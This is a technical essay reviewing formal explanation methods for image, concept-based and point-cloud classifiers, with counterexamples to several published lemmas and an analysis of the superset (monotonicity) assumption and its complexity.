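According to the abstract, the paper offers both the formal properties of logic-based explanations and efficient black-box algorithms, but no one kind of explanation in the paper has been shown to have both. The pixel sets defined over all images have the formal guarantee but no efficient algorithm, while the sets that ReX finds in about six seconds have a guarantee for only one way of filling in the other pixels.

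### Pasting pixels onto other photographs

Halpern's definition also allows sets of contexts between these extremes, such as a collection of real photographs. Chockler and Halpern describe superimposing a picture of a cat's head on other images. They score such an explanation partly by the probability that the classifier labels the resulting image "cat", so a head that covers more of the frame tends to score higher.

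Cooper and Amgoud restrict the images by testing explanations only against a dataset, which differs from restricting the contexts. Their test considers only the images in the dataset that already agree with the chosen pixels, so one pixel of a handwritten 1 with an unusual grey level can pass. The causal version would paste that pixel onto every 3. The classifier would presumably still label most of them as a 3, so the pixel would fail. This causal test takes $m$ runs of the classifier for $m$ images.

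The causal test is harder to pass by accident, but its composite images may not resemble any image in the collection. The superset property can also fail, because a photograph with a few restored pixels is usually not in the collection. The two approaches coincide when $\mathcal{K}$ contains every image.

Chockler and Halpern use the freedom to choose contexts for scans labelled "no tumour". Tumours are rare, so in a typical population nearly every scan keeps that label after one pixel is overwritten, and a single pixel would count as a good explanation. They suggest using scans of patients with suspected tumours, or considering only contexts in which everything outside the suspicious regions is a neutral colour. They also propose a net of pixels that can't belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than the smallest possible tumour. A doctor would learn more from any of these than from the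 empty set that masking can produce. They left implementation to later work.

### Four classifiers with three pixels

Several other results in Kelly and Chockler's paper connect the different kinds of explanation, and small classifiers make them easy to check. The table covers four classifiers of three-pixel black-and-white images. The image is all white, the class is "yes", and the mask is black.

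| "Yes" if the number of white pixels is | Minimal masked-sufficient sets | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| three (AND) | all three | all three | any one |
| at least one (OR) | any one | any one | all three |
| at least two (majority) | any two | any two | any two |
| odd (parity) | any one | all three | any one |

Every black-and-white image is a partial masking of the white one, so the AXps here are also the explanations over all partial maskings.

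According to Lemma 4.2 as printed, if several contexts include the fully masked image, every explanation over those contexts lies inside some explanation for the masked image alone. Parity is a counterexample. Its only AXp has three pixels, while its minimal masked-sufficient sets have one pixel each, so the AXp can't fit inside any of them. The proof relies on the claim that minimality is stricter when there are more contexts. But an explanation is minimal only among the sets that are sufficient in all of its contexts, and sufficiency in more contexts generally requires more pixels.

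The inclusion holds in the other direction. A set that passes in every context also passes for the fully masked image, so it is masked-sufficient. Removing as many pixels from it as possible while keeping it masked-sufficient leaves a minimal masked-sufficient set. By the same argument, every AXp contains an explanation over all partial maskings if pixels can take the masking value. This is why the sets for $(0.8, 0.4)$ grew from $\emptyset$ to $\{b\}$ to $\{a,b\}$.

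According to Lemma 4.7, contrastive explanations (CXps) are equivalent to minimal masked-sufficient sets, and both are equivalent to actual causes. On an image of three white pixels, majority and parity are consistent with this, but AND and OR are not. With AND, changing any one pixel to black turns "yes" into "no", so each pixel is a CXp, but the only set that gives "yes" on a black background is all three pixels. With OR, each pixel alone is masked-sufficient, but the only CXp is all three.

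The proof fails because it uses actual causes of two different events. A CXp is an actual cause of the class in the original image, since changing its pixels would change the class. A minimal masked-sufficient set is an actual cause of the class's absence in the fully masked image, since uncovering its pixels would restore the class. Each half of the lemma is correct for its own starting image, but the two halves don't establish a single equivalence.

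Chockler and colleagues state the second half correctly. In their version, a set of pixels is a minimal masked-sufficient set if and only if masking those pixels is an actual cause of the masked image not having the original class. They add the necessary assumption that the fully masked image has a different class. Masked-sufficient sets can therefore be read as contrastive explanations of the masked image, where each pixel can take only its masked or original value and all classes other than the original are merged into one. For AND, the masked image is black and labelled "no", and all three pixels must turn white to change the label.

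### Sets whose masking changes the class

Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels *necessary* if masking it in the original image changes the class and masking any proper subset does not. Lemma 4.3 relates these sets to sufficient ones without assuming any kind of monotonicity. It states that, for every classifier, each explanation over multiple contexts shares at least one pixel with each necessary set.

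A set $X$ that is sufficient under all partial maskings must share a pixel with every necessary set. Suppose instead that some necessary set $Y$ has no pixel in $X$. If we mask $Y$ and leave everything else visible, the class must change because $Y$ is necessary, but it must also stay the same because $X$ is sufficient and fully visible, which is a contradiction. The proof requires this masked image to be one of the contexts under which $X$ is sufficient. The set of all partial maskings includes it, and so does the set of all images if the masking value is a permitted pixel value, but a few arbitrary masked backgrounds might not.

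If each pixel can take only its original value or the mask value, then explanations over all partial maskings are ordinary AXps and necessary sets are ordinary CXps. The hitting-set duality of Ignatiev and colleagues then applies, so the explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the necessary sets. In the contrast detector at $(0.8, 0.4)$, $\{b\}$ is both the only necessary set and the only explanation over all partial maskings.

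The earlier lower bound from disjoint regions therefore also holds for masking. If masking each of 50 disjoint regions of a photograph on its own changes the label, every set that is sufficient under all partial maskings has at least 50 pixels.

The bound doesn't apply to ReX's sets, because a masked-sufficient set can be disjoint from a necessary one, as with parity. Kelly and Chockler mention the ladybug as another case. Masking everything in the photograph except the pixels visible in the eft image changes the label from "ladybug" to "eft", so the masked pixels contain a necessary set. The small ladybug set is still fully visible, so it is disjoint from that necessary set.

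Even two *complete* explanations can share no pixels. Kelly and Chockler require a complete explanation to be masked-sufficient and to change the class when masked. In the parity example, showing only $a$ gives "odd" and masking only $a$ gives "even", so $\{a\}$ is complete, as are $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$. Calling $a$ necessary therefore means only that masking $a$ alone changes the class. The classifier can still return "odd" when $a$ is masked along with other pixels. If sufficiency had to hold under all partial maskings, any two complete explanations would overlap, again by Lemma 4.3.

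Kelly and Chockler also state that necessary and complete explanations always exist, because the whole image can be used if no smaller set works. This assumes that some masking changes the class. For the contrast detector at $(0.5, 0.5)$ with a black mask, every masked version is flat, so there is no necessary set and no complete explanation.

### How hard it is to recognise an abductive explanation

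Kelly and Chockler conclude that deciding whether a given set of pixels is an AXp is co-NP-complete, which extends the result that Chockler and colleagues proved for masked-sufficient sets. If a set is not a minimal masked-sufficient set, there is short evidence of this that can be checked with one or two runs of the classifier, because either the set itself gives the wrong class or a smaller set gives the right one.

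The extension to many contexts follows the same pattern. To show that a set is not an explanation, one presents either a context in which it fails or a smaller set that works in every context. Kelly and Chockler treat both as quick to check. The first is quick because it takes one run of the classifier. The second takes a run for every context, which is quick only if the contexts can be listed. If the contexts are all images, confirming that the smaller set works is a sufficiency test, which Barceló and colleagues proved coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so the argument for membership in coNP fails.

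For classifiers that are quick to run, the correct complexity class is DP, whose problems require a "yes" to both an NP question and a coNP question. AXps are prime implicants, and recognising a prime implicant of a logical formula is DP-complete. Confirming that a set of $k$ pixels is an AXp requires a proof that the set is sufficient (the coNP part) and $k$ counterexamples, one for the release of each pixel (the NP part). The superset property makes further checks unnecessary.

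A small construction shows that the problem is as hard as anything in DP. Take two logical formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$ with no variables in common. Deciding whether $\varphi$ can be true and $\psi$ cannot is a standard DP-complete problem. Make one black-and-white pixel for each variable, white for true, and add a pixel $p$. The classifier returns "no" in two cases and "yes" otherwise:

- $p$ is black and $\varphi$ is true.
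- $p$ is white and $\psi$ is true.

Let the image be all white. We can assume $\psi$ is false when all its variables are true, since otherwise $\psi$ is satisfiable and there is nothing to decide. The image then has class "yes". Fixing $p$ at white guarantees "yes" exactly when $\psi$ is unsatisfiable. In that case, fixing no pixels fails to guarantee "yes" exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable. So $\{p\}$ is an AXp if and only if $\varphi$ is satisfiable and $\psi$ is unsatisfiable.

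If $\psi$ is an obvious contradiction, the question becomes whether $\varphi$ is satisfiable, which is NP-complete. Recognising an AXp therefore can't be in coNP unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt. The construction also works for all partial maskings, because black pixels can serve as masked ones. Its candidate is a single pixel, and checking masked sufficiency for a single pixel takes at most two runs of the classifier, one with the pixel visible and one with everything masked.

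The paper makes the same claim of co-NP-completeness for CXps, but the complexity depends on how many values a pixel can take. With two values, a CXp must change all its pixels to the only other value, so one run of the classifier shows whether the class changes. Refuting minimality takes one more run, so the problem is in coNP. With three values, this argument fails. Suppose an image is all black, and its class changes only if every pixel becomes white (true) or grey (false) in a pattern that satisfies a given formula. The set of all pixels is then a CXp exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is NP-complete.

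For a user, the difference between coNP and DP is what they can check without trusting the software. If a set is wrongly claimed to be sufficient, a single image with the same values at those pixels but another class always refutes the claim. A wrong claim that a set is minimal may have no short refutation, because refuting it means proving that a smaller set is sufficient. VeriX avoids this problem by supplying counterexamples for the pixels it keeps.

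## Concepts and point clouds: systems that assume the superset property

A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a reader, so two systems from 2026 build explanations from larger parts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Ronaldo Canizales and colleagues, explains a class with concepts such as "forest" or "harbour". MiSS explains the class of a three-dimensional shape with regions of its surface. Both systems assume the superset property, meaning that if some parts are enough for the class, adding more parts never changes the class.

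### Erasing a concept

Canizales and colleagues split a network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. Each concept corresponds to a direction in embedding space. To find the direction for "forest", they write dozens of captions such as "a photo of a forest" and average the captions' embeddings in CLIP, a model that gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. Linear maps convert embeddings from the network being explained to CLIP's and back.

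The *strength* of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the concept's direction. *Erasing* a concept means changing the embedding so that that concept's strength becomes zero and the strength of every other concept stays the same.

Practical procedures only approximate this. Canizales and colleagues propose one called Ortho, which makes the smallest change to an embedding that brings its dot product with the erased concept to zero and preserves its dot products with the other concepts. Suppose two concepts have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the embedding is $(1,1)$. Its dot products with them are 1 and 1.4. Erasing the first concept by subtracting its component gives $(0,1)$, which also lowers the second dot product to 0.8. Ortho gives $(0,1.75)$, which keeps it at 1.4. But the embedding's cosine similarity with the second concept still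 falls from 0.99 to 0.80, because the embedding is now longer.

Traces of an erased concept may also remain after the embedding is passed back into the original network. In one check on a ResNet18, a separately trained detector's score for "horns" fell from 0.65 before erasure to 0.42 after it.

### One forward pass instead of $2^{290}$

Let $z$ be the image's embedding, $k$ its class and $b$ a list with a 1 for each concept to retain and a 0 for each concept to erase. A set $X$ of concepts is sufficient if

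$$\forall b \in \{0,1\}^n:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{j \in X} (b_j = 1)\Big] \rightarrow \mathrm{head}(\mathrm{erase}(z,b)) = k$$

A *concept-based abductive explanation* is a subset-minimal set of this kind. It is an explanation over all partial maskings, with concepts in place of pixels, so the superset property holds for this definition without any assumption. Testing a set takes a lot of computation, because with 300 concepts, a set of 10 leaves $2^{290}$ choices of what else to erase.

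Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the head's output from class $k$ to another class. Under this assumption, one forward pass through the head, with every concept outside $X$ erased, is enough to test whether $X$ is sufficient. If the head returns another class, $X$ is not sufficient. If it returns $k$, $X$ is sufficient, because we can reach every other choice of which outside concepts to erase by restoring them one at a time, and no step changes the class.

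The assumption can fail when a concept counts against the predicted class. Suppose a network labels a photograph "deer" rather than "car". With every concept erased, the score for deer is 1 lower than the score for car. Retaining "antlers" adds 2 to deer's score relative to car's, as does retaining "forest", while retaining "road" subtracts 2.

| Retained concepts | Deer's lead | Class |
|---|---|---|
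| none | −1 | car |
| antlers | 1 | deer |
| antlers, road | −1 | car |
| antlers, road, forest | 1 | deer |

The class changes and then changes back, as it did for the ladybug. The one-pass test accepts $\{\text{antlers}\}$, but this set is not sufficient, because erasing only "forest" changes the class to "car". The only abductive explanation is $\{\text{antlers}, \text{forest}\}$, which keeps deer at least 1 ahead whether or not "road" is present.

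### How often restoring concepts kept the class

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on five models. They used RIVAL10, which contains ten classes of animals and objects from ImageNet, and EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. They grouped images by the model's behaviour, such as deer that it labels correctly or rivers that it labels "annual crop".

For each behaviour, they took the 50 abductive explanations that applied to the most images and chose five random images for each explanation. They then added ten random concepts one by one, running the head after each addition. $O_A$ is the percentage of these 2,500 runs that gave the original class. $O_C$ comes from the reverse test, in which they started with concepts whose erasure changes the class, erased more, and counted how often the class stayed changed. A dash means there were too few images.

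| Model | Images | Behaviour | $O_A$ | $O_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | RIVAL10 | deer, correct | 87.80% | 88.84% |
| CLIP | RIVAL10 | equine labelled car | – | 92.32% |
| ResNet18 | RIVAL10 | car, correct | 72.20% | 87.16% |
| ResNet18 | RIVAL10 | truck, mislabelled | 65.46% | 93.93% |
| ResNet18 | EuroSAT | annual crop, correct | 70.88% | 72.04% |
| ResNet18 | EuroSAT | river labelled annual crop | 52.52% | 89.96% |
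| VGG19 | RIVAL10 | cat, correct | 75.32% | 75.76% |
| VGG19 | RIVAL10 | deer labelled car | – | 83.40% |
| VGG19 | EuroSAT | annual crop, correct | 98.86% | 78.60% |
| VGG19 | EuroSAT | lake labelled pasture | 99.12% | 79.64% |

They conclude that the class survives in the great majority of cases, which supports their abductive explanations in a probabilistic sense. That is generous for the mislabelled rivers, where the class survived in only 52.52% of runs. It also understates the problem for individual explanations, because a single failed run proves that a set is not sufficient for that image. Since 47.48% of the river runs failed, at least that share of the tested pairs of explanation and image had a failure. The share could be much higher if the failures were spread across many pairs.

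Canizales and colleagues deliberately kept the additions close to the fully erased embedding. A uniform draw from all $2^{290}$ choices would retain about half of the free concepts and leave the embedding near the original, where the class rarely changes. They argue that such samples would inflate the rates, which seems right. But random additions are still a mild test, because someone trying to refute an explanation would restore the concepts that favour another class, like "road" in the deer example. The test also covers only Ortho and only the most widely shared explanations.

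### Which results need the assumption

The abductive explanations need the superset property, because the one-pass test shows only that a set works when everything else is erased. Contrastive explanations need less. Suppose $Y$ is a subset-minimal set such that erasing some part of it changes the class. That part must be all of $Y$, since otherwise $Y$ would not be minimal. One pass with exactly $Y$ erased therefore confirms the change.

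Canizales and colleagues prove this without the assumption and conclude that violations do not affect the correctness of their algorithms for contrastive explanations. However, the proof is about the definition, and one of their procedures shrinks a contrastive set by removing one concept at a time. This can fail for the parity classifier. Erasing all three white pixels changes "odd" to "even", but erasing any two does not, so the procedure keeps all three even though erasing any one would be enough. Their exhaustive algorithm avoids this by testing single concepts before pairs.

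A faster algorithm, XpEnum, can miss explanations as well. It proposes sets that share a concept with every contrastive explanation found so far, and it never proposes a set that contains an abductive explanation it has already accepted. On the deer photograph, it can run as follows:

1. It proposes the empty set, which gives "car". Erasing all three concepts therefore changes the class, and shrinking this set in the order antlers, road, forest leaves the contrastive explanation $\{\text{antlers}\}$.
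2. It proposes $\{\text{antlers}\}$, which passes the one-pass test, and accepts it as an abductive explanation.
3. Every further proposal would have to include "antlers" without containing the accepted set. This is impossible, so the search ends.

The abductive explanation is wrong, and the search has missed the contrastive explanation $\{\text{forest}\}$.

An exact test for Ortho may need only slightly more computation. Ortho subtracts a fixed vector for each erased concept, regardless of which others it erases. The maps between the two spaces are linear apart from a constant, and the head in these experiments appears to be the network's last linear layer. If nothing else rescales the embedding after erasure, each retained concept changes the lead over each rival class by a fixed amount, as in the deer example. The worst case for a given rival then retains exactly the free concepts that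 reduce the lead over it. This requires one sum per rival, or nine sums for ten classes, and the deletion algorithm could use them to find true abductive explanations without assuming the superset property.

The experiments are still useful for seeing what the models respond to. For each of the four behaviours that Canizales and colleagues examine in most detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure procedure. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones. Some explanations were plausible, such as "harbour" for a ship, but the most widely shared explanations of CLIP's "annual crop" label included "fairy" and "coal". These may come from a quirk of the model or from an inaccurate concept direction, and the explanations alone aren't enough to tell which.

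### Keeping a shape's class with random fillings

A *point cloud* is a set of points in space, for example from a laser scan, that describes the surface of an object. In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) group neighbouring points into regions called superpoints. A *coalition* is a set of superpoints to keep. They replace each superpoint outside the coalition with a random patch from a training shape, rescaled and moved to fit the gap.

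A coalition $C$ is sufficient for class $y$ if the classifier $f$ returns $y$ with probability at least $\tau$ under these fillings:

$$\Pr[f(\tilde{P}_C) = y] \ge \tau$$

Here $\tilde{P}_C$ is the shape with $C$ kept and random patches elsewhere. A *minimal sufficient set* is a sufficient coalition with no sufficient proper subset. The experiments use $\tau = 0.85$, so up to 15% of the fillings may change the class.

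The system estimates the probability by running the classifier on batches of 100 filled shapes. It stops when a statistical bound puts the probability clearly above or below $\tau$. If the result is still unclear after 500 shapes, it accepts the coalition whenever the observed share is at least $\tau$, so a coalition whose true probability is 0.84 can pass.

The search works like this:

1. A solver proposes a coalition. It favours small coalitions and superpoints that have done well in earlier tests.
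2. If the coalition fails, the search discards it and all its subsets.
3. If a coalition of $k$ superpoints passes, the search looks only for coalitions with at most $k-1$.
4. When no candidates remain, the search returns the smallest coalition that passed.

Step 2 relies on the superset property. If a subset of a failed coalition were sufficient, the property would make the failed coalition sufficient too. Rejecting a coalition of six superpoints therefore rules out its 63 proper subsets without testing them. The search can also postpone testing small coalitions, because any sufficient one would extend to a sufficient coalition at the next size up. If the property holds and every test is correct, a completed search proves that no smaller coalition is sufficient.

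Xing and Lagniez acknowledge that without the superset assumption, checking the removal of each superpoint individually shows only that no single superpoint can be removed. Their search doesn't guarantee even this, because it may have discarded one of those smaller coalitions for being a subset of another coalition that failed.

### One superpoint out of forty

Xing and Lagniez tested MiSS by explaining two classifiers, PointNet and PointMLP, on shapes from ModelNet40 (16 superpoints per shape) and ShapeNet (40 per shape). *Precision* is the share of random fillings that keep the class. *Coverage* is the share of randomly chosen coalitions that contain the explanation, so smaller explanations have higher coverage.

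| Shapes and classifier | Precision, MiSS | Precision, Anchors | Coverage, MiSS | Time, MiSS | Time to first sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 87.01% | 58.62% | 14.88% | 39.0 s | 22.7 s |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 90.18% | 83.32% | 32.12% | 20.0 s | 10.1 s |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 94.98% | 93.82% | 45.15% | 36.1 s | 4.1 s |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 97.19% | 95.83% | 46.29% | 20.9 s | 3.6 s |

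MiSS has a clear advantage in precision on ModelNet40 and a small one on ShapeNet. MiSS also uses precision to accept or reject coalitions, so a good score is expected. Raising the time limit from 30 to 240 seconds hardly changed precision or coverage.

The average coverage on ShapeNet, above 45%, suggests that most explanations contain only one superpoint, which is odd. According to the listed settings, a random coalition includes each superpoint with probability 0.5, so an explanation with one superpoint has a coverage of 50%, and one with two has 25%. An average above 45% therefore requires at least about four in five explanations to contain a single superpoint. In most cases, then, one region of the original shape combined with 39 foreign patches was enough to keep the class.

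That region may not matter much, because the patches take the positions and sizes of the regions they replace. The outline of a chair could survive even if every patch came from another object. The empty coalition would then be sufficient, and it would be the only minimal sufficient set. MiSS can't detect this because its test rejects the empty coalition without running the classifier. Running the classifier on a few hundred shapes made entirely of patches from other objects would show whether the empty coalition is sufficient.

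Xing and Lagniez don't test the superset property on these classifiers or report how many searches finished with a proof of minimality. A search that reaches its time limit returns a coalition that passed the test, but a smaller one may also pass.

### Two pixels that break the assumption

Sufficiency under random fillings can lack the superset property, as the contrast detector showed. A simpler classifier shows how this affects a search like MiSS's. Its input is two pixels, each on (1) or off (0), and it returns the target class if pixel 1 is off or pixel 2 is on. The image is $(1,1)$, and each free pixel is on with probability 1/2.

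| Fixed pixels | Fillings that keep the class | Probability | Sufficient at $\tau = 0.7$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | yes |
| pixel 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | no |
| pixel 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 | yes |
| both | 1 of 1 | 1 | yes |

Fixing pixel 1 at its original value lowers the probability because it excludes the fillings in which pixel 1 is off, all of which have the target class. On its own, the original value is evidence against the class.

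Discarding the subsets of a failed set is unsafe here, because $\{1\}$ fails and its subset $\emptyset$ passes. The same can happen with larger sets. Suppose the target class also requires two new pixels, 3 and 4, to be on, and all four pixels are on in the image. Then $\{3,4\}$ keeps the class with probability 0.75, but $\{1,3,4\}$ keeps it with probability 0.5. A search that tests the sets of three pixels first rejects all of them except $\{2,3,4\}$. Every pair is contained in at least one of the three rejected sets, so the search discards all the pairs and wrongly certifies $\{2,3,4\}$ as smallest.

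At $\tau = 1$, the superset property holds if the random choices are independent. A set then passes only if no filling that can occur changes the class, and fixing more pixels can't create new fillings. But no finite number of random samples can prove that a probability is exactly 1, so MiSS needs a lower threshold to be testable, and with a lower threshold the superset property can fail.

### Settling for single removals

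The usual response is to require only a weaker form of minimality. Izza and colleagues call a set *locally minimal* if it passes the probability threshold and removing any single feature makes it fail. This is the same as subset-minimality for ordinary AXps but weaker for probabilistic explanations, since removing two features together may give a set that passes.

Testing a set for local minimality takes one probability calculation per feature and one for the set itself. The difficulty then depends on how hard each calculation is. For decision trees, Izza and colleagues can count in polynomial time how many fillings reach each class, so they can find locally minimal explanations efficiently. In one of their examples, a tree has three features, and fixing features 1 and 3 guarantees the given input's class. Fixing feature 3 alone keeps the class for 15 of the 16 fillings, so feature 3 is a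 shorter explanation at a threshold of 0.93.

With rare exceptions, the locally minimal sets in the reported experiments were also subset-minimal. Those experiments used decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision graphs, so they provide little evidence about neural networks, where a retained part may support different classes depending on its surroundings.

As with masking, one pass of the deletion algorithm may not even produce a locally minimal set. If it tries to free pixel 2 first in the two-pixel example, it returns $\{2\}$, although the empty set passes. The algorithm in Izza and colleagues' paper makes only one pass, so it can return such a set. Repeating the passes until no other feature can be freed takes at most about $n^2$ tests for $n$ features.

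### Averaging over images restores the property

*Unifying Formal Explanations* puts all these notions into one form. Each has a *value function* $v$ that gives every set of features a number, and an explanation is a minimal set $S$ with $v(S) \ge \delta$. For a probabilistic explanation of a single image $x$, the function is

$$v(S) = \Pr_{z}\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big]$$

This is the probability that a random image $z$ has the same class as $x$, given that it agrees with $x$ on $S$. The two-pixel example shows that this probability is not monotone. A *global* explanation averages it over all images $x$ to identify which features usually determine the class, whatever their values. The paper proves that adding a feature to the set never lowers this average.

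A short calculation shows why. Group the images by their values on $S$, and let $p_c$ be the share of class $c$ in a group. Two images drawn independently from the group both have class $c$ with probability $p_c^2$, so the global value is the average over groups of

$$\sum_c p_c^2$$

Adding a feature to $S$ splits each group into smaller ones. The average of the squared shares in the smaller groups is at least the square of the average share, so the value cannot fall. For the two-pixel classifier, the global value is 0.625 with no pixel fixed, 0.75 with either one fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

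With monotonicity, one pass of the deletion algorithm is enough again. If $v$ is also easy to evaluate, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes polynomial time. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this result holds for any classifier that can be run, including a neural network, because evaluating $v$ only requires comparing the images in the dataset. The same task is NP-hard for a single input, even for decision trees.

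The global value is also *supermodular*, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. In the example, pixel 2 adds 0.125 to the empty set and 0.25 to $\{1\}$. For a fixed dataset, the paper uses such properties to find global explanations whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For single inputs, it proves that no bounded approximation is possible in general under standard complexity assumptions.

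These results don't justify the superset assumption in MiSS or the concept-based system, because both explain particular inputs. A global explanation of an image classifier would be a set of pixel positions whose values usually determine the class across all images, but objects appear in different places in different images. In a fixed dataset of photographs, a few exact pixel values also often match only one photograph, so two draws from the matching images always have the same class. A handful of arbitrary positions can therefore score close to 1 without telling us anything about the objects in the pictures.

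### Proofs about parts that resemble training images

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, by Jules Soria and colleagues, seeks actual guarantees at a level above pixels. It studies networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with *prototypes*, the internal representations of parts of training images. The encoder produces a vector for each location in the image. The network compares these vectors with each prototype, and the prototype's *activation* is its highest similarity to any of them. A linear layer turns the activations into class scores.

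These networks usually explain a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. Soria and colleagues use two kinds of penguin to show how this can mislead. The prototype names are only for illustration.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
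| yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins by 115 to 47, and the network's one-prototype explanation is "royal beak". Another image could have the same royal beak activation of 8, along with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. The royal beak would still be the top prototype, but the emperor penguin would win by 137 to 115, so the same explanation fits both classes.

An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of facts about the internal representation that guarantees the class for every image that satisfies them. One way to build it is to fix activations from highest to lowest and use the last one fixed as an upper bound on the rest. With only the royal beak fixed at 8, the other activations can reach 8, and the emperor can score higher. If the neck patch is also fixed at 3, no remaining activation can exceed 3. In the worst case, the emperor-beak and black-back activations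 are 3 and the yellow-crest activation is 0. The royal penguin still scores 95 to the emperor's 81, so two prototypes are enough. The neck patch is evidence for an emperor, but it belongs in the explanation of a royal penguin because its low activation limits how strong that evidence can be.

Soria and colleagues also fix distances at individual locations. If a location's vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, then by the triangle inequality the vector is at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. This limits the second prototype's similarity without a solver. The method uses such limits to bound the class scores and accepts the explanation only if the predicted class must score highest. The limits may be looser than necessary, so an explanation can contain more facts than it needs, but a successful proof covers every image that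 matches the explanation.

The guarantee covers the network's numbers but not the names people give them. If a prototype responds to pale feathers as well as to beaks, the proof remains valid, but "it has a royal beak" poorly describes what the network detected. The concept-based explanations have the same weakness and also lack the proof.

Fixing more distances can only rule out representations, so true sufficiency has the superset property here without any assumption. Proofs that use the triangle inequality also have it, because each new distance can only tighten the limits. The property is not guaranteed for a method that encloses a vector's possible positions in a sphere and draws a new sphere after each added distance.

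Suppose a vector is at distance 1 from two prototypes that are themselves 1 apart. A third prototype lies on the line through them, 2 from the first and 1 from the second. The first distance alone implies that the vector is at least 1 from the third prototype. When the second distance is added, the new sphere is smaller, with a radius of 0.87, but its centre is halfway between the first two prototypes, so it extends closer to the third. The lower limit drops to 0.63, so adding a true fact can make a proof fail. Keeping the tighter of the old and new limits at each step would prevent this.
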